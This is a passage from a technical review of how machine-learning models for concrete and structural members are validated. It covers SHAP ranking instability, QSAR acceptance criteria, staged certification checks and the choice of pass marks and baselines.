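*Shear strength prediction of RC beams using mechanics-informed machine learning* (2026) found a similar problem in beams with stirrups. Nine algorithms trained on data from 193 experiments predicted shear strength accurately, but their SHAP rankings of the inputs were inconsistent. Replacing the original inputs with ones based on mechanics made the rankings consistent, and accuracy remained high.

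Correlated inputs are a likely reason for the original disagreement. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe how this can happen in boosted trees. Suppose width and depth carry nearly the same information. A tiny numerical difference may decide which one the first tree uses. Later trees correct the remaining errors, which slightly favour the input already used, so its advantage grows. Another random seed could favour the other input, with almost no change in accuracy.

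Making the model larger didn't help. A single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of any method tested. Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models gave much more reproducible rankings.

Inputs based on mechanics can reduce this ambiguity. For example, if researchers replace width and depth with their product, the algorithms no longer divide importance between two variables, so the rankings are easier to interpret.

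Agreement between algorithms doesn't show that they are right, though. All nine learned from the same 193 beams, so any accidental link between depth and reinforcement would affect them all. The choice of inputs can also produce agreement. If one input were the strength predicted by a design code, every algorithm would probably rank it first, even if the code were wrong about large beams.

The researchers also derived an equation from the mechanics-informed model. Its R² of 0.95 was calculated on the entire data set, including beams used to develop the equation. A better test would be whether the mechanics-based inputs reduce errors on held-out studies or on beams larger than those used for training.

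### Naser's argument about contradictory explanations

Naser describes the Rashomon effect as a paradox for engineers because equally good models can lead to different interpretations of the same data. If a column's fire resistance depends mainly on its concrete cover in one model and on its width in another, an engineer can't tell from the models' accuracy which interpretation is right.

Naser's example, however, compares two explanation methods on one model rather than comparing equally accurate models. The model is a random forest that predicts the fire resistance of concrete columns, with an R² of 0.89 on the training set and 0.75 on the test set. He explained its predictions with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the predictions near a single specimen. He then looked for columns where the two methods gave the same input opposite signs.

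SHAP and a local linear model can give the same input opposite signs and both be correct. Suppose a column has 30 mm of cover, the average is 40 mm, and each extra millimetre adds two minutes of fire resistance. The SHAP value of cover is then −20 minutes, because it measures the effect of having 10 mm less cover than average. A local linear model has a slope of +2 minutes per millimetre, which is the effect of adding cover.

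Naser recommends checking every explanation against known mechanics before accepting it, comparing several methods, and setting limits on how much they may disagree. The check against mechanics is the most useful of these, provided engineers decide in advance what they expect. Naser's paper first describes lower fire resistance under more eccentric loads as consistent with mechanics, but later appears to call the same trend unrealistic.

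Other fields offer better evidence for the effect Naser defines. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared six models that used 47 inputs and differed in accuracy by less than four percentage points. The correlations between their full SHAP rankings were high, at 0.83 to 0.98, mainly because most inputs hardly mattered in any of the models. The average overlap between two models' top five inputs was only 0.44, or roughly three shared inputs out of five. Overlap here is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

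### Refitting without the input

Shuffling an input shows how much a particular trained model relies on it, while removing the input and retraining shows whether a model trained without it can predict about as well. The two results can differ greatly. If shuffling depth doubles the error but retraining without depth raises it by only 2%, other inputs must carry nearly the same information.

Ghorayeb and colleagues refitted a gradient-boosted model on different groups of inputs to predict water demand, the amount of water a cement needs to reach a standard consistency. Fineness here means the surface area of the powder, measured by air flow.

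| Inputs | R² |
|---|---|
| Oxides only | 0.297 |
| Fineness only | 0.460 |
| Fineness and particle sizes | 0.484 |
| Fineness and oxides | 0.656 |
| All of these | 0.713 |

Fineness and oxides had almost equal SHAP shares, 38% and 39%, yet fineness alone predicts water demand much better than oxides alone. Both results can be right, because the SHAP shares apply to the model with all the inputs. Leaving out the oxides lowers R² by 0.23, while leaving out the particle sizes lowers it by only 0.06, since fineness already contains much of the information in the particle sizes.

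Researchers should retune the model each time they refit it and score it on held-out data that matches the intended use. If mechanics requires an input, a small loss of accuracy without it is not enough reason to remove it. For example, width may be able to stand in for depth in a database where the two always vary together, but not for an unusually deep and narrow beam.

Adding an input can also help check whether a model lacks relevant information. When Ghorayeb and colleagues added the producer's identity to models of 28-day strength, the R² of a linear model rose from 0.63 to 0.70, while that of XGBoost was essentially unchanged. Producer identity alone had an R² of only 0.05. The improvement suggests that the linear model lacked some information about each plant, such as its use of grinding aids. A study label can serve the same purpose for beams, although the final model can't use it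 to predict specimens from a new study.

### Grouping correlated inputs

When several inputs describe nearly the same property, the importance assigned to each one is largely arbitrary. To measure their importance as a group, researchers can shuffle them together, so that each specimen receives a complete set of values from another specimen, or add up their SHAP values before taking the absolute value. They should also avoid using both a set of measurements and quantities calculated from it as inputs. Ghorayeb and colleagues used either the measured oxides or the mineral contents calculated from them, but not both in the same model.

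The grouping should reflect mechanics and the correlations in the training set. Width, depth and span, for example, might form a size group. Shuffling them together keeps each beam's proportions realistic, but it can still pair a large beam with reinforcement found only in small ones.

### Repeating over resamples and algorithms

A single ranking of inputs does not show how stable that ranking is. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They also prove that if equally good models rank two correlated inputs in opposite orders, no complete ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable when the model is retrained. Researchers should therefore report such inputs as tied.

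Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models. Changing only the random seed isn't enough for structural data, because every model still learns from the same specimens. A more thorough check is:

1. Draw 25 or more resamples of the data by selecting whole studies at random, and keep the unselected studies for testing.
2. Train several kinds of algorithm on each resample.
3. Set aside any model whose error is clearly higher than the best, since its ranking may differ simply because it is a poor model.
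4. Calculate the importance of each group of inputs on the unselected studies.
5. Report the range for each group, and how often the leading groups change order.

Averaging importance rankings across resamples makes them more stable, but it can't remove a bias that all the resamples share. If every study used light reinforcement in its deep beams, each resample will have the same pattern. If an input's importance varies widely between resamples, or if a top-ranked input has no mechanical explanation, that is a good reason to plan an experiment that varies only that input.

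## Combining the checks into a decision to accept or reject

A model can pass some of these checks and fail others, and an engineer still has to decide whether to use it. Drug designers faced the same problem earlier and drew up lists of thresholds for a model to meet, which some structural engineers have since adopted. These lists are a useful start, but most of their criteria are calculated from the same measured and predicted values as R², so they miss the same problems.

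### The Golbraikh and Tropsha criteria

Drug designers predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure with what they call QSAR models (for "quantitative structure-activity relationship"). In 2002, Golbraikh and Tropsha published a list of criteria for such models, after showing that a good cross-validation score on the training set often says nothing about accuracy on a test set. The list uses straight lines through the origin. With y for measured and p for predicted values, their slopes are

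k = Σ(y × p) / Σp²

k′ = Σ(y × p) / Σy²

Here k is the slope when we plot measured against predicted values, and k′ is the slope with the axes swapped. A further term describes how well the line with slope k fits:

r₀² = 1 − Σ(y − k p)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The corresponding term for the swapped axes is r₀′². According to *Computational investigation of unsaturated ketone derivatives as MAO-B inhibitors* and *Molecular docking and QSAR studies for modeling the antimalarial activity*, which both apply the list, the main conditions are:

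- The cross-validated R² on the training set is above 0.5.
- On the test set, r² is above 0.6.
- Either (r² − r₀²)/r² is below 0.1 and k is between 0.85 and 1.15, or the same holds for r₀′² and k′.
- The difference between r₀² and r₀′² is below 0.3.

For the five beams with predictions 20% too high, k is 0.83 and k′ is 1.20. Both slopes are outside the limits, so the model fails because of its bias, even though r², r₀² and r₀′² are all exactly 1. The model with predictions 20% too low also fails, with a k of 1.25 and a k′ of 0.80, so a paper should print the slopes and not just the word "pass".

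The limits are wide, however. A model that overestimates every beam by 14% has a k of 0.88 and a k′ of 1.14, and passes. The result can also depend on how researchers read the list. The model that is 60 kN too high for every beam, and 60% too high for the weakest, has a k of 0.86 and a k′ of 1.16. It passes if only one slope must be within the limits, but fails if both must be, as *QSAR Modeling and Fragment Contribution Analysis of N-Benzyltryptamines* requires.

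Tropsha himself later helped criticise the list. In *Beware of R2*, Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015) constructed two sets of poor predictions that pass the list's test-set criteria. In one, r² is 0.60 but R² is only 0.22. In the other, every prediction is 85% of the measured value, so r² is 1, but the values span such a narrow range that R² is −1.28. They recommend two simpler criteria, a test-set R² above 0.6 and an RMSE below about 10% of the range of measured values.

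Those rules would reject the model that is 20% too high, since its RMSE of 66 kN is 17% of the beams' 400 kN range. They would accept the model that is 20 kN too high for every beam, since its R² is 0.98 and its RMSE is 5% of the range, although all its predictions are unsafe.

### The lists in structural engineering

Much of the structural work with such lists concerns equations found by genetic programming. Gandomi and Alavi's *A new multi-gene genetic programming approach to nonlinear system modeling* (2011) is an early example of the method, though it doesn't use such a list. They fitted equations for concrete strength and the bending of steel tubes, among other problems, and judged them by the correlation coefficient, MAE and RMSE on about 20% of the data. They tried several random splits and chose one in which the training and test sets had similar minimums, maximums, means and standard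 deviations. This gives a stable score, but it also makes the test set resemble the training set by design.

Gandomi and Alavi recommended these equations for "pre-design purposes". Two years later, their *Expression Programming Techniques for Formulation of Structural Engineering Systems* (2013) described equations for the shear strength of columns and the energy demand on steel frames as suitable for "routine design practice", a much more demanding use that requires more than a close fit.

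Later papers added the drug designers' criteria. *Predicting 28-day compressive strength of fibre-reinforced self-compacting concrete*, published in 2024, uses two kinds of genetic programming, gene expression programming (GEP) and multi-expression programming (MEP), to fit equations to 70% of 78 mixes. It reports slopes of 0.99 for both equations and concludes from those criteria that they will predict strength accurately. It also compares them with ordinary regression and runs a sensitivity analysis on the better of the two equations. This validation is broader than R² alone, but simple checks on the published figures reveal three problems.

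With these data, slopes near 1 are weak evidence that a model is valid. The strengths have a mean of 48.1 MPa and a standard deviation of 12.9 MPa, so a model that predicted 48.1 MPa for every mix would pass the slope test, with a k of 1.00 and a k′ of 0.93.

The scores for MEP are also inconsistent. A validation R² of 0.973 and an RMSE of 3.58 MPa imply that the measured strengths have a standard deviation of about 21.8 MPa. But all 78 strengths lie between 28.2 and 68.5 MPa, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 20.1 MPa. The 0.973 may be the squared correlation, r², rather than R², or the 0.973 and the RMSE may come from different data.

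The third problem appears when we put the average mix into the printed equations. The linear regression gives 47.6 MPa and MEP gives 45.9 MPa, both plausible. The GEP equation, ranked best in the paper, gives about 2.6 million MPa because it contains a large term raised to the fourth power. This is presumably a misprint, since the reported errors are small. No criterion on the list could reveal it, because the researchers calculated the criteria from their software's predictions rather than from the printed equation. An engineer would find it in a few minutes by trying the equation on one mix.

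### Five lists and 44 models

Lists of validation checks would usually agree if they measured validity reliably. *Comparison of various methods for validity evaluation of QSAR models* (Shayanfar and Shayanfar, 2022) applied five such lists to 44 published drug models with test sets of 4 to 22 compounds.

| Method | Main requirement | Models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Golbraikh and Tropsha | r² above 0.6, slopes near 1 and a good fit through the origin | 33 |
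| Roy's r²ₘ | r² × [1 − √(r² − r₀²)] above 0.5 | 26 |
| Concordance correlation | Agreement with the line of perfect prediction above 0.8 | 29 |
| Comparison of errors | r² above 0.6, and test errors not significantly different from training errors | 26 |
| Errors relative to range | Small average error and small scatter, compared with the range of the training data | 24 |

The last figure combines 17 models rated "good" and 7 rated "moderately good". If both ratings count as acceptance, the five methods agree on only 25 of the 44 models in the full results, accepting 16 and rejecting 9. They disagree on the other 19 (43%).

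The slope criterion rejected none of the 44 models. Even a model with an r² of 0.088 passed, with slopes of 1.02 and 0.97. For that same model, r₀² is −2.26 by the formula above but 0.995 by the one in SPSS, a common statistics package, so whether a model is accepted can depend on the software.

Some disagreements are about what counts as a fault. Three models had a concordance above 0.9, but their average test errors were 1.7 to 2.6 times their training errors, which Shayanfar and Shayanfar consider unacceptable. That seems too strict, because a flexible model nearly always fits its training data more closely than new data, and these test errors were still under 10% of the training range. The same comparison can be too lenient when errors vary widely, as with one model that passed it with a concordance of only 0.55.

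Nobody knows which of the 44 models would predict new compounds well, so the study measures how well the lists agree, not whether any list is correct. Shayanfar and Shayanfar conclude that no single method is enough to accept or reject a model. In *Beware of Unreliable Q2!*, Todeschini, Ballabio and Grisoni (2016) reached a similarly critical view mathematically. Only one of the five related measures they examined satisfied all four of their principles, and it was neither the concordance measure nor Roy's.

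### Faults outside the lists

A model could pass all five lists and still have the most serious faults described earlier. For example, near copies of the test specimens in the training set improve r², the slopes and the concordance just as they improve R².

XGBoost's R² was well above the limit of 0.6 on the random test set of alkali-activated concretes, but negative in most held-out studies. The model that predicted falling concrete strength under rising pressure also fitted well at pressures between those in its training data. To detect these problems, researchers have to change the data split or the inputs, not the formula for the score.

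### Scores, rankings and required passes

A weighted score is a weighted average of the checks, each expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores of two of the earlier models of the five beams, with weights of 60% for R², 30% for the share of expected trends that the model follows and 10% for the share of safe predictions. We assume that both models follow every trend.

| | 20 kN too high for every beam | 20% too low for every beam |
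|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Expected trends followed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Safe predictions | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted score | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The model that overestimates every beam ranks first. Its advantage in R² raises its score by 0.12, while its complete failure on safety lowers it by only 0.10. Shifting weight from R² to safety reverses the order once safety counts for about 12%, but there is no basis in mechanics for choosing between 10% and 12%. With any weights, a high enough result on one check can make up for a failure on another.

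Ranking adds up each model's place on every measure, so researchers don't have to choose weights. It always produces a winner, even if none of the models is fit for use. It also counts squared error twice if researchers include both R² and RMSE.

Required passes work more like structural design itself. An engineer checks a beam for bending and for shear, and spare bending strength does not excuse a lack of shear strength. Likewise, a model has to meet a separate limit for each kind of fault. A practical order is:

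1. Write down the intended use, the range of inputs, a simple baseline and all the pass marks.
2. Look for duplicates and impossible scores, and work out at least one prediction by hand if the model is an equation.
3. Compare the model with the baseline by cross-validation, keeping related specimens together.
4. Examine the measured-to-predicted ratios, both overall and across the range of each main input.
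5. Compare the predicted trends with mechanics.
6. Score the model once on the untouched test set.
7. If the use demands it, check prediction intervals and test new specimens.

This order puts the checks that take the least effort first and keeps the test set unused while researchers are still repairing the model. Researchers can sometimes repair a model that fails a check. For example, subtracting 20 kN from every prediction would fix the first model in the table. But if they find a fault in step 6 and correct it, they have used the test set for development and need new data to judge the corrected model.

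Requiring a model to pass every check has a drawback too, because a good model can fail one by chance. If a good model has a 95% chance of passing each of seven independent checks, its chance of passing all seven is about 70%. A narrow failure on a small test set is therefore a reason to collect more data before rejecting the model. Ranking is useful at the end, for choosing among the models that passed.

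### Which checks each use needs

The checks a model needs depend on how its predictions will be used. In screening, a laboratory casts and crushes the most promising mixes anyway, so a wrong prediction wastes a batch of concrete. In early design, an engineer uses the model to choose rough dimensions and later checks them with the design code. When an engineer relies on the model to check a member, an unsafe error can end up in the building without any further check. An error in a code provision can affect thousands of structures whose dimensions nobody knows yet.

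The table is a synthesis of the checks in the earlier sections, not a standard, and some projects will need more.

| Check | Fault it detects | Screening mixes | Early design | Checking a member | Code provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, possible scores, prediction worked by hand | Copied records, wrong figures, misprints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simple baseline | Complexity without a gain in accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
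| Held-out groups | Memorised mixes or laboratory habits | Mixes, or studies if the laboratory is new | Studies | Studies | Laboratories |
| Rank correlation | Wrong order of candidates | Yes | No | No | No |
| Measured-to-predicted ratios by range | Unsafe bias | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parametric analysis | Impossible trends | Main inputs | Main inputs | Around the member | Whole range |
| Distance from training data | Extrapolation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
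| Importance over resampled studies | Unstable reliance on particular inputs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interval coverage and lowest ratios | Understated uncertainty, large unsafe errors | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability analysis | Inadequate safety factor | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New experiments | Faults shared by all existing data | The chosen mixes | No | If the member is unusual | Several laboratories |

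A model can be useful for screening even when its errors rule out every other use. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a neural network that predicts the melting points of ionic liquids, which are salts that melt at unusually low temperatures. On 154 test compounds, its R² was only 0.17, but its rank correlation, which compares the predicted order with the measured order and has a maximum of 1, was 0.66. A chemist looking for the liquids with the lowest melting points could still save a lot of laboratory time by using it.

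For a single member, an engineer should also run a mechanics-based calculation, because an individual prediction can be far too high, as when one beam failed at 38% of XGBoost's prediction.

### A staged framework for aircraft structures

The aircraft industry offers a more developed example. Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certification*, describe a ten-step framework that came out of a collaboration between Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid. Their example is a neural network that predicts six reserve factors for parts of a fuselage from 26 inputs, such as loads and location. Each factor runs from 0, an extreme risk of one type of failure, to 5, a very low risk. The steps are:

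1. Assemble the data.
2. Check the split between training and test sets.
3. Choose and train the model.
4. Calculate the overall errors.
5. Study the full distribution of errors.
6. Look for inputs where errors are larger.
7. Look for output values where errors are larger.
8. Find out which inputs the model relies on.
9. Improve the model or data, and set limits on its use.
10. Build prediction intervals and check their coverage.

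The framework includes loops, so a fault in a later step sends the engineers back to an earlier one.

Step 4 gave an R² of 0.999 on about a million test cases, and many papers would have stopped there. In step 5, Lacasa and colleagues found rare, very large errors in both directions, some of which dangerously underestimated the risk of failure. A normal distribution fitted to the errors made such cases look far rarer than they were. Step 6 showed that the errors varied much more at four of the stringers, the stiffeners that run along the fuselage, than at most others. For one load, the errors had no linear trend (p = 0.59), so a correlation coefficient alone would have missed that the average error differed significantly between ranges of the load (p = 0.01).

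Step 2 requires at least 95% of test cases to be valid. For each test case, the engineers measure the distance to the nearest training case at the same location on the fuselage. The test case is valid if this distance falls within the middle 95% of the distances between neighbouring training cases there. The lower limit is a good way to find test cases that nearly copy training cases, and it would be useful for concrete databases. The upper limit suits a model that engineers will use only on cases similar to its training data. In a beam database, it would count unusually deep beams as invalid, even though they show whether a model can extrapolate.

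The final step also needs a correction. The engineers calculate 28 intervals for this network: one from all the errors, one that depends on the predicted value, and one for each input. The overlap of these intervals is the least conservative choice, although the paper calls it the most conservative. It can't be wider than the narrowest interval, so it contains the true value no more often than any single interval does. A cautious engineer would use the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit.

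Lacasa and colleagues set thresholds for the data split and for interval coverage, but no overall rule for accepting the network. Structural engineers could adopt their sequence of checks fairly easily. The detailed error distributions are harder to reproduce, because a million test cases are enough to study each stringer separately, while a database of 784 beams has few specimens in most parts of its range.

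### Objections to fixed pass marks

Thresholds are partly arbitrary. One of the 44 drug models had an r² of 0.960 but failed the Golbraikh and Tropsha list because one term was 0.101 and had to be below 0.1. Its test set contained only four compounds, so a different sample could easily have changed the result. *Externally Predictive QSAR Models* applies known biases to millions of artificial data sets to make the limits of different criteria comparable. This can make the lists equally strict, but it doesn't show how much error a beam design can tolerate.

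The model's intended use is a better source of acceptance limits. For punching shear, researchers could require a learned model's predictions to scatter less than Eurocode 2's on slabs from laboratories not represented in the training data. The exact limit would depend on the database, but it would have a clear engineering meaning, unlike an r² of 0.6.

A long list of checks also gives researchers more results to choose from. An author could present 35 of the 44 models as valid by choosing the most favourable of the five lists for each model, but only 16 if every model had to pass all five. To limit such selection, researchers can fix the criteria before opening the test set by depositing a dated file that states the intended use, the split, the baseline, each measure with its formula and each pass mark. The paper then reports every result, including the failures, and explains any change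 of plan. This doesn't prevent all selective reporting, because researchers may already know published data, but readers can see whether the pass marks changed.

Small data sets are a harder problem. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of specimens are weaker than a model's lower limit, a laboratory needs 59 independent specimens, none of them weaker than that limit. Replacing the 5% with the Eurocode probability of 0.0012 raises the number to about 2,500. Few structural databases are that large, and their specimens are not independent. Engineers can still work out a prediction by hand and plot the trends, because neither needs new specimens. The result of the other checks may be "not established". The model could then be acceptable for screening or early design, but not for checking a member.

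A simpler equation may also be good enough. Naser (2026), in *When to use machine learning?*, warns that indiscriminate use of machine learning can waste resources and add complexity, and sets out criteria for when to prefer it to traditional engineering methods. One way to apply this advice is to compare the model with a simple baseline. For the fibre-reinforced concretes, linear regression had an average error of 3.2 MPa, compared with 2.75 MPa for MEP and 2.11 MPa for GEP. With only about 23 validation mixes, MEP's 0.45 MPa advantage over linear regression could be due to chance. GEP's larger advantage is a better reason to use it, once someone corrects the printed equation.

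Researchers should give the baseline the same training data and the same held-out groups as the learned model. For beams, the code equation with its leading constant refitted is a good baseline. In the soil study, the R² of gradient boosting on sources left out of the fitting was only 0.011 higher than that of the five-constant equation. For a gain that small, most engineers would sensibly choose the equation because they can check it by hand.
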